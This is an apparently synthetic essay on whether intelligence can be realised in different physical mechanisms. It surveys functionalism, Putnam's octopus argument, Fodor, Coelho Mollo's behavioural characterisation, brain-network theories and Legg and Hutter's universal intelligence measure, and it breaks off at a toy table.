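# Multiple realisability as a requirement on theories of intelligence

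## What it means to say that intelligence could be realised in different ways

A property is multiply realisable if systems with different underlying mechanisms can have it. Philosophers of mind took up this idea in the 1960s while debating whether pain is identical to a brain state, and it has since spread as far as physics and biochemistry. It matters for intelligence because researchers call people, birds, octopuses and computer programs intelligent, although they work in very different ways internally. Anyone who offers a theory of intelligence takes a position, at least tacitly, on whether the underlying mechanism matters.

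The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* uses mousetraps and diamonds to separate functional kinds, which depend on what a thing does, from kinds that depend on what a thing consists of. A mousetrap is anything that catches or kills mice, whether it uses a metal bar on a spring, glue, a box or poison. A diamond is carbon in a particular crystal lattice, so cubic zirconia, which looks much like it, would not become diamond even if it were just as hard and clear. A realiser is the particular structure or process that gives a system the property in question, such as the spring and bar in one mousetrap or the glue in another. A system's substrate is the material it consists of, such as steel, living neurons or silicon.

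Not every difference between two systems makes them different realisations. The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro illustrate this with watches in *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017). Digital and analogue watches count as different realisations because they both keep time but use different mechanisms. Two analogue watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length do not count, because that is ordinary variation within one kind. An hourglass does not count either, because it is not enough like a watch. So anyone who claims multiple realisation has to show that the systems share the property and that the difference between them affects how they come to have it.

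### Behaviourism, identity theory and functionalism

Functionalists think that minds are like mousetraps. Their view grew up in opposition to two others.

Logical behaviourists held that a statement about someone's mental state means the same as a statement about how that person is disposed to behave. To call Amelia thirsty is to say that, other things being equal, she would drink if someone offered her water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives this example and the standard objection to the view. A man who believes it is about to rain may leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys getting wet. His behaviour depends on his desires as well as his beliefs, so no particular behaviour follows from the belief alone.

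Type identity theorists held that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, in the way that water is H2O. In the stock example, pain is the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres. A type is a kind of thing, and a token is an individual instance of it, so the string 1 1 2 contains two types of numeral but three tokens. Because the identity theory is about types, it implies that every instance of pain is the same kind of neural event.

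For a functionalist, a state is pain if it plays the right causal role. Bodily injury tends to cause it, and it tends to cause the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire for it to stop and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. C-fibre firing may play that role in humans while something in silicon plays it in a Martian. Unlike behaviourists, functionalists also consider what happens inside the system, since two creatures can behave alike and be in different states. The same distinction applies to criteria for intelligence. A behavioural criterion depends only on what a system does, while a functional criterion also depends on the causes and effects of its internal states, but neither requires a particular substrate.

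### Putnam's octopus

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam published the best-known argument against the identity theory in 1967. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, the reprinted text, works out what a defender of the theory would have to show. In numbered form the argument runs:

1. If the identity theory is true, then for each type of mental state there is one physical-chemical state of the brain that a creature is in exactly when it has that mental state.
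2. This has to hold as a law of nature, for mammals, reptiles, molluscs and any extraterrestrial life capable of having the mental state.
3. At least one mental state, such as hunger, occurs in both mammals and octopuses, and the physical-chemical state that goes with it very probably differs between them.
4. So the identity theory is very probably false.

Octopuses are molluscs, and their lineage separated from ours very early in evolution. If octopuses and humans share even one mental state that is physically realised differently in each, the identity theory is false, because it is meant to cover every mental state.

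The argument depends mainly on the third premise, which Putnam did not claim to have proved. He said that his grounds were not a priori, meaning that they did not come from reasoning alone; he thought another hypothesis more plausible on the evidence. He also gave the best consideration on the other side. The eyes of octopuses and mammals have almost the same structure although they evolved from different kinds of cells, so evolution might conceivably arrive at one physical basis for pain everywhere, though he called that an ambitious hypothesis. He rejected one way of rescuing the theory, which is to define "the human hunger state or the octopus hunger state" as a single physical state. This seems right, because a definition of this kind can save any identity claim and so supports none.

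Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He modelled an organism as a probabilistic automaton, a machine described by a table. For every state *Sᵢ* and sensory input *Iⱼ*, the table gives the probability that the machine will go next into state *Sₖ* and the probability that it will produce output *Oₗ*. The table doesn't specify what the states consist of. This proposal introduces the notion of realisation; according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, the argument about the octopus needs only the weaker notion of correlation. A concrete system realises an abstract description when the relations among its physical states match the relations among the states in the description. If the table has *S₁* leading to *S₂* with probability 0.73 on a certain input, a brain that realises the table has two physical states related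 in that way.

Putnam admitted that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description, so the definition is informative only if it specifies the right kind of table. He gave only a sketch of what that requires: something like a set of preferences, something like an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that signal damage.

Putnam had a further reason for expecting the functional description to apply across species. We identify hunger and thirst by behaviour, and similar behaviour gives us some reason to suspect similar functional organisation, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. People mostly judge intelligence by behaviour too, so the same inference can be made about intelligence. But Putnam did not equate mental states with behaviour. Arguing against the behaviourists, he imagined two animals with all their motor nerves cut, one of which has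 also lost its pain fibres. Neither can do anything, yet the one with intact pain fibres feels pain.

Defenders of the identity theory have a good reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces to the philosopher David Lewis. Pain may have one physical basis for each type of nervous system. Similarly, "there is only one winning lottery number" is consistent with 03 winning this week and 61 last week, because there is one winner per week. Temperature also varies in its physical basis. In a gas it is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, in a solid it is something a little different, and in a plasma it is different again. Jaegwon Kim later defended "local" reductions of this sort, one for each kind of structure, while agreeing that a single general reduction was unavailable.

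The reply saves a version of the identity theory, but it leaves open why the human state and the octopus state are both pain. The corresponding question is the main one for intelligence, because comparing a person with an octopus or a program requires a general notion of intelligence as well as the local ones.

### Fodor and the special sciences

In *Special Sciences*, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1974) extended the argument beyond pain and used it against the idea that every science must in the end reduce to physics. A "special science" is any science other than basic physics, such as economics or psychology. Suppose such a science contains a law, *S₁ → S₂*. On the account of reduction that Fodor was attacking, reducing this law requires a physical law, *P₁ → P₂*, and two "bridge laws", *S₁ ↔ P₁* and *S₂ ↔ P₂*, which tie each term of the special-science law to a kind in physics.

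Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. Every monetary exchange is a physical event, but some involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills and some involve signing a cheque. A bridge law linking monetary exchange (*S*) to physics would therefore need a long disjunction of physical descriptions, *S ↔ P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ*, and to be true it would have to cover every monetary system that could exist as well as those that do. Fodor thought there was no chance that such a disjunction picks out a kind that figures in the laws of physics.

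Fodor argued that even if each item on the list has its own physical law, the whole list may not have one. In his example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and it is a law that friction causes heat, but it does not seem to be a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. He conceded that nobody is strictly forced to agree, but anyone who disagrees can no longer say that the kinds of a science are the things its laws are about.

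Minds and money can be realised in different ways and still be physical. Fodor accepted what he called token physicalism, the view that each individual event a science describes is a physical event. He rejected the further claim that each type of event a science describes is a physical type. He thought psychology would still be needed even if neurologists had perfect instruments, because they would not sort events into the kinds that psychologists need.

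Fodor also appealed to automata, which might satisfy psychological descriptions without satisfying any neurological ones. This part of his case is weaker. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an argument from possible thinking machines begs the question, because it assumes that someone could build a thinking thing without copying human brain states, which the identity theorist denies. The objection does not affect his point about money, but whether psychology is like economics in this respect is a matter for evidence.

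### What counts as a different mechanism

This report has so far used "different mechanism" loosely. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, offered a way to be more precise. He held that to understand any device that processes information, one has to explain it at three levels. The first is the task, which covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The second is the algorithm and representation, which covers how the device encodes its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The third is the physical implementation.

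An abacus and a chip can both add 27 and 15. On a simple abacus with ten beads to a wire, the user starts with two beads pushed across on the tens wire and seven on the ones wire. To add 15, she pushes one more across on the tens wire and then needs to push five on the ones wire, where only three are left. She pushes those three, clears the full wire, pushes one bead on the tens wire in exchange, and then pushes the remaining two on the ones wire. The abacus now shows four tens and two ones, or 42. A chip stores the same numbers in base two, as 11011 and 01111, using high and low voltages. Its circuits add the digits in each column, starting from the right, and carry a 1 to the next column whenever the total reaches two. The result is 101010, which is 42 in base two.

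The two are identical at the level of the task but have almost nothing in common at the level of implementation. Whether they match at the middle level depends on how coarsely we describe them. Both follow the same procedure of adding place by place and carrying when a place overflows, but one counts in tens and the other in twos, so a finer description shows different steps. How coarsely or finely we describe a property or mechanism is its grain, and two people can disagree about whether a case shows multiple realisation only because they have chosen different grains.

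The middle level can also vary while the material stays the same. Some silicon adding circuits pass the carry along from column to column, as above, and others work out several carries at once. Marr thought the levels were loosely connected but not independent. A brain has thousands of times more connections than nerve cells, whereas a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, so some algorithms suit one better than the other.

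These cases match two senses of "mechanism" that the philosopher Coelho Mollo distinguishes in *Intelligent Behaviour* (2022). In the structural sense, two mechanisms differ if their physical parts differ, as the abacus and the chip do. In the functional sense, they differ if their internal functions are organised differently, whatever their parts, as the two silicon circuits do. He thinks intelligence probably has different realisers in both senses, though the case is clearer for the structural one.

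### Three claims

People who call intelligence multiply realisable may mean any of three things.

People who say that intelligence could be realised in different ways may be making any of three claims. The first is that intelligence *could* have different realisers, which is multiple realisability proper. The second is that it *does* have different realisers, which is multiple realisation. This is a claim about actual animals and machines, so it needs evidence, and some philosophers, including Polger and Shapiro, doubt that the evidence offered for minds in general is as good as most of their colleagues suppose. The third is that a theory of intelligence *should not assume at the outset* that there is only one kind of realiser. Coelho Mollo makes all three claims in a single paragraph and lists the third among five requirements on a notion of intelligence.

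This report is about the third claim, the multiple realisability requirement, which is weaker than the other two. The second claim, that intelligence does have different realisers, implies the first, that it could have them. The third claim is a rule about where an inquiry should start and implies neither of the others, so someone who suspects that only brains can be intelligent can follow it in good faith.

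An identity theorist has reason to insist on this requirement. People could discover that water is H2O because they could already identify water without mentioning hydrogen. Lewis and David Armstrong treated pain the same way. They first identified it by its typical causes and effects, and then asked what has those causes and effects in human beings. If they had included C-fibres in the definition of pain, the identity of the two would have been a stipulation rather than a discovery. Coelho Mollo likewise allows that later work may overturn the requirement, for instance by showing that intelligence needs one particular set of computations.

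A view about which substrates can support intelligence does not settle which can support consciousness, or vice versa. Some philosophers accept functionalism about belief but reject it about sensation. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends a permissive view of the substrates of both, but extending a view from one to the other requires a separate argument.

The requirement rules out any definition of intelligence as, say, whatever the human cortex does. Such a definition commits the error of chauvinism, which means denying a property to systems that have it. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block calls the opposite error, granting a property to systems that lack it, liberalism. Leaving mechanism out of the definition protects a theory against chauvinism but not against liberalism. The theorist still has to say what intelligent systems have in common, narrowly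 enough to exclude thermostats and mousetraps.

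## Coelho Mollo's proposal: five requirements and a behavioural characterisation

A definition of intelligence that leaves out mechanism still has to say what intelligence is, and Coelho Mollo, a philosopher at Umeå University in Sweden, tries to do this. He begins with the confusion among researchers who study intelligence. Psychologists have mostly written tests for humans and then tried to explain why some people score higher than others, without agreeing on what the tests measure. AI researchers have taken human intelligence as their benchmark and rarely spelled out what they mean by it. Students of animal behaviour rank species as more or less intelligent, usually without clear criteria. Coelho Mollo thinks the notion is worth keeping if researchers can find a version that all these fields could share, though he admits he is tempted to drop it from science altogether. He sets out five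 requirements for a shared version: species-neutrality, origin-neutrality, multiple realisability, epistemic distinctiveness and responsiveness to scientific practice.

### The reasons for the requirements

Species-neutrality means not favouring one species in advance. People have tended to treat abilities that only humans seemed to have, such as understanding language, playing chess or doing formal logic, as the test of intelligence. Coelho Mollo objects that this ties intelligence to the abilities and needs of one species without justification. His main worry is practical, though. People who study octopuses and people who build robots would either have no shared notion of intelligence or have to keep comparing their subjects with a human standard that has little to do with what an octopus needs.

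Origin-neutrality applies the same rule to how a system came about, whether by natural selection or by design. If biological intelligence is the standard, artificial systems either don't count as intelligent or look like poor imitations, and researchers may overlook forms of intelligence that only artificial systems could have.

Multiple realisability is the corresponding rule for mechanism. It is distinct from the other two, though they are easy to confuse because a system of another species or origin usually has another mechanism as well. If engineers built a working copy of a human brain, neuron for neuron, it would have a different origin from the original but the same mechanism. A definition of intelligence as manipulating symbols according to logical rules favours no species and applies to machines as readily as to animals, but it specifies in advance how an intelligent system has to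 work inside.

Coelho Mollo applies the rule to both the structural and the functional sense of "mechanism", and to groups as well as individuals. He thinks the discovery that intelligence needs one particular set of computations could overturn the rule, but this would count only against the functional reading. Neurons and chips might still both perform those computations, just as an abacus and a chip can both carry a one. Overturning the structural reading would require showing that only one kind of physical structure can support intelligence, which calls for quite different research.

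Epistemic distinctiveness requires the notion of intelligence to pick out phenomena that need their own explanations. If "intelligent" meant the same as "cognitive" or "rational", scientists could do without it. Coelho Mollo does not require the notion to match a natural kind, a grouping that exists whether or not anyone finds it useful. Responsiveness to scientific practice means refining the way scientists already use the word, because a notion that ignored their usage would not be useful to them. He does not want to combine all the existing definitions, since they contradict each other and some break the neutrality requirements.

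Neutrality about species, origin and mechanism tends to widen the notion of intelligence, and a notion wide enough to cover everything would not be distinctive. In most of his later choices, Coelho Mollo tries to make the notion both neutral and distinctive.

### Four features of behaviour

Scientists have proposed a great many definitions of intelligence over the past century or so, and people in the field often complain that they do not agree. Coelho Mollo thinks the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the same few features keep coming up. He turns them into features of behaviour. A system is intelligent, on his characterisation, if its behaviour is often enough:

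- general, meaning appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- flexible, meaning that it changes appropriately when circumstances are new, altered or uncertain;
- goal-directed, meaning appropriate given the goals that the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, meaning that it changes appropriately in light of the system's earlier dealings with the world.

Flexibility differs from adaptivity. A driver who slows down on her first icy road is being flexible. If she skids anyway and takes another route the following winter, she is being adaptive. The words "often enough" exclude systems that do the right thing once or twice by luck.

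Coelho Mollo says that the neutrality requirements "invite" a purely behavioural characterisation. If it can't refer to species, origin or inner workings, it can only refer to what the system does. Behaviour is also fairly easy to observe and test, although he grants that it is harder to sort into kinds.

"Invite" seems the right word, because the requirements do not force him to this conclusion. A functional criterion can apply equally to neurons and silicon, so it is compatible with the structural reading. It is harder to reconcile with the functional reading, since any condition on internal organisation favours some organisations over others. But a very coarse condition would rule out little. For example, requiring only that a system work out its responses instead of looking them up in a store would still allow brains, most programs and most imaginable aliens. So a theorist could accept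 the spirit of all five requirements and still want to consider a system's internal organisation.

The clause about goals may also bring in more than behaviour. A river flows round obstacles to reach the sea, but nobody thinks it has the goal of getting there. A wolf chasing a deer does have a goal. Part of the difference is behavioural, since the wolf will try another method when one fails. But our confidence that the wolf has a goal also comes partly from what we know about how wolves work and how they evolved. If that knowledge affects which goals we find plausible, the characterisation depends partly on mechanism and origin, though it was supposed to be free of both.

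### Why it is not a definition

A strict definition would state necessary and sufficient conditions for being intelligent, and Coelho Mollo doubts that most interesting scientific concepts have such conditions. He calls his characterisation operational, meaning that it gives researchers a workable way of deciding which systems to treat as intelligent without making any claim about the essence of intelligence. He describes the four features as a "behavioural symptomatology". Doctors similarly recognise measles by a fever and a rash without thinking that the disease consists of these symptoms, and a patient can have measles without the rash.

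Ned Block's imaginary machine, which finds every reply in a giant stored table, is meant to show that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Coelho Mollo replies that an operational characterisation can fail in contrived cases and still be useful for real ones. He says much the same about people with locked-in syndrome, who are awake and thinking but almost completely paralysed. In their case we have to rely on other grounds, such as whether the person belongs to a type that typically behaves intelligently, or whether the person still has the dispositions to behave but something is blocking them. Putnam's two animals with severed motor nerves would have to be judged in the same way.

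The drawback is that the proposal becomes hard to refute, because no single counterexample can show that it is wrong. Evidence that it doesn't help researchers study actual animals and machines could count against it, but finding that evidence would take empirical research.

An operational characterisation also leaves the question of mechanism for later. Once scientists have identified intelligent systems by their behaviour, they can ask how each system produces that behaviour. Coelho Mollo thinks that certain demanding kinds of representation are part of the answer for some systems.

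### Between cognition and rationality

One of the five requirements is distinctiveness, but the four features have not so far distinguished intelligence from related concepts. Coelho Mollo places intelligence between cognition and rationality.

He uses "cognition" broadly to cover perception, memory, habits, inborn learning biases and much else that is automatic and inflexible, because cognitive scientists study all of these. Theorists disagree about what makes a process cognitive. The mainstream view is that cognition is computation over internal representations. Others identify it with the self-maintenance and self-organisation found in all living things, so that even bacteria have a simple form of cognition. He leaves the question open, though he finds the representational view more promising.

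Rationality is much narrower than intelligence. Philosophers and psychologists tend to call a creature rational if it reasons its way to its beliefs. Economists and evolutionary biologists tend to call it rational if its behaviour comes close to the optimum set by some model, whatever process produces that behaviour. Both uses set a standard of correctness that an animal can be intelligent without meeting.

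The three notions only partly overlap. A program that chooses winning moves in chess or Go may be rational within that one domain, which Coelho Mollo calls "pointillist" rationality, without being intelligent. If cognition requires self-maintenance, a computer system could be general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive, and so intelligent, without being cognitive.

Generality and flexibility come in degrees, so Coelho Mollo must decide how to treat systems that have only a little of each. A liberal view would grant some intelligence to nearly everything, with bacteria and plants near the bottom of the scale. This resembles what Block calls liberalism, except that its defenders embrace it. Coelho Mollo prefers a conservative view, which sets a vague threshold below which behaviour no longer counts as a sign of intelligence. Researchers should set the threshold wherever it makes the notion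 of intelligence most useful.

He defends the threshold with a dilemma. If the liberal says that bacteria have a low level of intelligence, this adds almost nothing to calling them cognitive. If the liberal then draws further distinctions to mark how bacteria differ from apes, those distinctions serve the same purpose as the threshold.

The second half of this is convincing. The first half depends on bacteria being cognitive, which is clear on the self-maintenance view but much less so on the representational view that Coelho Mollo leans towards. If bacteria turn out not to manipulate representations, calling them slightly intelligent would convey something that calling them cognitive does not. The liberal would still have to explain what that is, and why we should use the same word for it as for what apes have.

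### A chess program, a slime mould and a dog

A chess program seems to have a goal, because nearly everything it does makes sense as an attempt to win. It is flexible within the game, because it still finds good moves when the game reaches a position that nobody has played before, as most games do after a couple of dozen moves. Adaptivity varies between programs. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on its engineers to adjust it between games, whereas the Go program AlphaGo became strong partly by playing against itself.

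The chess program lacks generality. Coelho Mollo says that a system which behaves appropriately in only one kind of task, such as recognising objects in different scenes, does not have the generality he means. But whether the program is general depends on how finely we divide up circumstances. It is very general if every chess position counts as a new circumstance, and not general at all if chess counts as a single one. He concedes that nobody can settle this precisely, and certainly not in advance. The coarser count seems right for chess, because the program is competent only under the rules it was built for. It has no way of taking in, for example, a change to how knights move.

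Slime moulds are harder to place. *Physarum polycephalum* is a yellow organism that spreads over rotting wood as one giant cell with many nuclei and no neurons. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let one fill a small maze and put food at two points. It withdrew from the dead ends and formed a tube along a short route between the two points. In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour made slime moulds cross a bridge coated with quinine or caffeine, bitter substances they normally avoid, to reach food. Over several days they stopped hesitating, but after a couple of days away from the substance they hesitated again.

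There is a fair case that slime moulds are goal-directed, and some evidence that they are adaptive. They also show a kind of flexibility by adjusting their shape when conditions change. They have little generality, since they do little besides grow towards food and away from harm. On the liberal view they are a little intelligent, while on the conservative view they probably fall below the threshold, though new experiments could change that. Coelho Mollo likewise holds plants, fungi and bacteria to a demanding standard, and treats whether they meet it as an empirical question to which the lack of a brain is irrelevant.

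A dog meets the standard easily. It finds food, gets on with other dogs, follows human gestures, guards things and finds its way home. Its flexibility has limits, though. In 2001 Péter Pongrácz and colleagues put a toy or food on the other side of a V-shaped wire fence, and dogs were slow to work out that they had to walk away from the reward to get round the end of the fence. They did much better after watching a person do it, so the experiment is also good evidence of adaptivity. "Often enough" allows for this sort of failure. A dog that sometimes gets stuck behind a fence is still far above any threshold useful for studying animals.

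The chess program ranks below the dog in intelligence, even though it beats any human at chess. A standard that treated skill at chess as a mark of intelligence, as people once did, would have ranked the program above the dog.

### The parieto-frontal theory as a contrast

Many neuroscientists mean something different by a theory of intelligence. The best-known example is the parieto-frontal integration theory, or P-FIT. Jung and Haier (2007), in *The Parieto-Frontal Integration Theory (P-FIT) of intelligence*, reviewed 37 brain-imaging studies of people who had taken tests of intelligence or reasoning. They concluded that differences in scores are associated with differences in a network spread across the brain. The main parts of this network are in the frontal lobes, behind the forehead, and the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the head. The temporal and occipital lobes also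 contribute, as do the nerve fibres that connect these areas.

The scores behind this research usually reflect what psychologists call *g*, or general cognitive function. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* captures this shared pattern. It typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in people's performance, according to Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (*General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, 2026).

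The theory has held up in part. Buchanan and colleagues point out that the original review drew on small samples, varied methods and very little data on the brain's wiring. Later work found that the volumes of several regions missing from the original list, such as the insula and the thalamus, also correlate with *g*. Their own study of 38,824 people found that *g* was associated with connections all over the brain. Almost every parietal region showed a strong association, but so did regions in every other lobe.

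Results that single out the theory's own regions are more favourable. Thiele, Faskowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing*, scanned 67 young adults while they worked out the missing pieces of patterns. The researchers measured how widely each brain region's connections spread across the brain's networks. This measure correlated more strongly with test scores in the frontal and parietal regions that Jung and Haier had named than in the rest of the cortex. Jung co-wrote the study, and the team acknowledges that the sample is small. In *Choosing explanation over performance*, researchers tried to predict people's intelligence from brain connections. Connections between the theory's regions predicted it less accurately than connections from the whole brain, but in several cases more accurately than the same number of connections chosen at random.

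Some researchers now want to replace the emphasis on particular regions with a theory of the whole network. *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026) reports support for such a theory in data from 831 healthy young adults. But Petrova (2026), in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*, describes research in which broad measures of the whole network failed to predict ability and the connection patterns of individual regions did better. The 2007 theory now looks incomplete. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* describes it as a "trellis" on which to hang diverse findings, which seems about right.

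Even good results of this kind could not show what intelligence is in general. The method compares people, so it can detect only what varies between them. If every human brain has some feature that people need in order to think, that feature will not correlate with differences in test scores, and the studies will not detect it. Runners differ in speed partly because of their muscles and leg length, but a list of those differences would not explain what running is, let alone swimming.

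The variation is also only partly explained. Total brain volume is one of the most reliable correlates of *g*, and the correlation reported in *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning* is 0.275. Squared, this means that brain volume is associated with under 8 per cent of the variation in scores.

Jung and Haier also identify their regions by Brodmann areas, a numbered map of the cortex, and an octopus has no cortex. *g* comes from the pattern of scores across people who take human tests. A definition of intelligence based on the theory would violate species-neutrality, origin-neutrality and multiple realisability. But Jung and Haier were asking about the normal human nervous system, and their theory violates none of these requirements as an account of why people differ. It is a local theory, of the kind Lewis and Kim had in mind for pain. Coelho Mollo's proposal attempts to characterise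 intelligence in general, which would let us say what the human theory is a local theory of.

### Polger and Shapiro's case against the requirement

In *Aliens, Octopuses, and Robots, Again*, Polger and Shapiro reject multiple realisability as a constraint on theories of perception and cognition. Many philosophers accept this constraint, which requires a theory to accommodate alien and artificial minds that nobody has yet found or built. Polger and Shapiro argue that nothing in the present evidence or in current theories of cognition suggests that cognition has essential features that would oblige us to accept it. They allow that a discovery or an invention could change this, but do not think that large language models have.

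In another paper, *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) ask why philosophers still find multiple realisation obvious after fifty years of objections. They argue that people reason from computers, inferring that thinking can have different realisers because it is a kind of computing and any program can run on different hardware. Polger and Shapiro dispute each step of this reasoning.

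Being like a computer is not the same as being one. We can describe digestion as a function from undigested food to digested food, but that does not make the stomach a computer. Even if brains do compute, the word "abstract" is ambiguous. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, which no physical object has, and it is abstract in the way that numbers are. A laptop or a brain is abstract only in the sense that we can describe it while leaving out details, and leaving out details does not create new realisers. If water is H2O, it does not become multiply realisable when someone describes it as "the stuff that fills the oceans".

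They make a similar point about Fodor's example of money. Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, is supposed to hold whatever the money is made of. But it originally concerned coins, and people spent the worn or clipped ones and kept those that still had their full weight of metal, so the law was about the physical condition of the money. This is a good objection to Fodor's choice of example, though it does not show that every economic law is like this.

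Polger and Shapiro also doubt many of the reported cases from biology. In an entry for the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (2024), Polger describes ferrets whose visual nerves experimenters had redirected to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, which looks like vision with a new realiser. Sceptics reply that this is not a clear case of the same ability with a different mechanism, because the ferrets saw much worse than ordinary ferrets and the rewired area had developed some of the anatomy of normal visual cortex.

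Much of this criticism does not apply to Coelho Mollo's requirement. Polger and Shapiro attack a constraint that obliges a theory to include minds nobody has found, whereas his requirement only forbids a notion of intelligence from excluding such minds before anyone has looked. A researcher could therefore start with a neutral notion, find the evidence for other realisers poor, and agree with Polger and Shapiro while still meeting Coelho Mollo's requirement.

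They do disagree about the evidence. Coelho Mollo thinks current knowledge makes it "very plausible" that intelligence has different realisers, but he gives no worked case there. The point about water is also relevant to his characterisation. Because a purely behavioural description leaves out every internal detail, two systems could satisfy it and have nothing important in common. The variety of realisers would then come from the looseness of the description. His requirement of epistemic distinctiveness guards against this, since a grouping that supported no shared explanations would fail it. He argues that the notion has a distinct role, but only further research can show whether it supports explanations that hold for dogs, octopuses and machines alike.

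Polger and Shapiro's more demanding claim is that cognition is holistic. They argue that a system has cognitive capacities only if it satisfies an overall psychological theory, so impressive communication is not enough. The man who leaves his umbrella at home because he likes getting wet shows why somebody might think so. We can make sense of his belief about the rain only together with his desires, and presumably his memories and perceptions too.

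Their demand concerns cognition, and Coelho Mollo separates cognition from intelligence, so both sides could in principle be right. If we extend the demand to intelligence, the result depends on which psychological theory the system has to satisfy. A detailed theory of human psychology would exclude octopuses, and perhaps dogs, for being unlike us, which is the chauvinism that species-neutrality is meant to prevent. A theory general enough to fit an octopus could specify only loosely how psychological states are organised, and it could hardly require neurons without a separate argument. It would then be a functional criterion, compatible with the structural reading of the requirement and only mildly in tension with the functional one.

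Even a mild functional criterion could let scientists question whether a system is intelligent because of its internal organisation, which a purely behavioural criterion does not allow. If scientists found the same computations in every system that shows Coelho Mollo's four features, he could accept this as a discovery and give up the requirement of multiple realisability. But suppose they found one system with all four features whose internal organisation was so unlike the rest that they doubted it was intelligent. Under his characterisation, its behaviour already settles that it is, so they would have to call the case atypical or let mechanism count after all.

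## Universal intelligence: a measure that mentions no mechanism

Coelho Mollo's characterisation helps researchers decide which systems count as intelligent, but it does not measure how intelligent each one is. Fifteen years earlier, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a single number for any system. They wanted a measure that would cover humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots without depending on particular hardware, such as silicon or neurons. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts, concluded that the common core was an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this as an equation.

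### The equation term by term

Legg and Hutter model an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time and win half the rounds. If they are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

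The universal intelligence of an agent π, written Υ(π), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

The agent, π, is only a rule. For every possible history of signals, it gives the probability of each action the agent might take next. The thing following the rule could be a program or, as Legg and Hutter say, a human pushing buttons.

The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. This cap keeps the total reward finite even though the interaction never ends.

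V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with a playground slide. In round *k* the agent can rest at the bottom for a reward of 2^(−*k*−4), or climb for no reward and slide down in the next round for a much bigger reward. Over the first two rounds, resting earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and sliding earns 0.25. An agent that only considers its next reward will rest forever, so its V will be low.

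K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a very short program ("print 0 a trillion times"), whereas most random strings of that length have no program much shorter than the string itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

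Some weighting is unavoidable, because equal weights on infinitely many environments would not give a finite sum. Legg and Hutter chose to weight environments by simplicity, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If an intelligence test shows 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next number, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, and it gives 58, but we would think it odd to answer 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

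None of these terms refers to what the agent is made of or how it works. Even K measures the complexity of the environment, and the agent can have any degree of complexity. The measure therefore meets the multiple realisability requirement on both the structural and the functional reading. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional", but it is a behavioural criterion, since only the agent's inputs and outputs matter. They accept that a machine could therefore get its score from a huge store of precomputed answers.

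The measure's result for chess programs is also consistent with Coelho Mollo's view. Deep Blue does very well in one environment and fails in nearly all the others, so its score is very low. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought after each observation, usually repeats the best action, and acts at random a tenth of the time. This learner picks up simple regularities in almost any environment, so it scores higher than Deep Blue.

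The measure still assumes that the agent tries to get the reward. Coelho Mollo judges behaviour by the goals a system plausibly has, whereas here the environment sets the goal. A cat with no interest in the treats on offer would score badly however clever it was. Legg and Hutter mention a more accurate framework, with a separate goal system that turns the state of the world into rewards, but leave it out for simplicity.

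### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on its language, so Legg and Hutter define K relative to a reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program. A toy example shows how much the choice of machine can matter. Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, and two agents. The specialist gets a reward of 1 in A and nothing elsewhere, while the generalist gets 0.8 everywhere.

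| Environment | Weight on the first machine | Weight on the second machine | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2⁻² = 0.25 | 2⁻¹ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 2⁻³ = 0.125 | 2⁻⁴ = 0.0625 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125 | 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125 | 0 | 0.8 |

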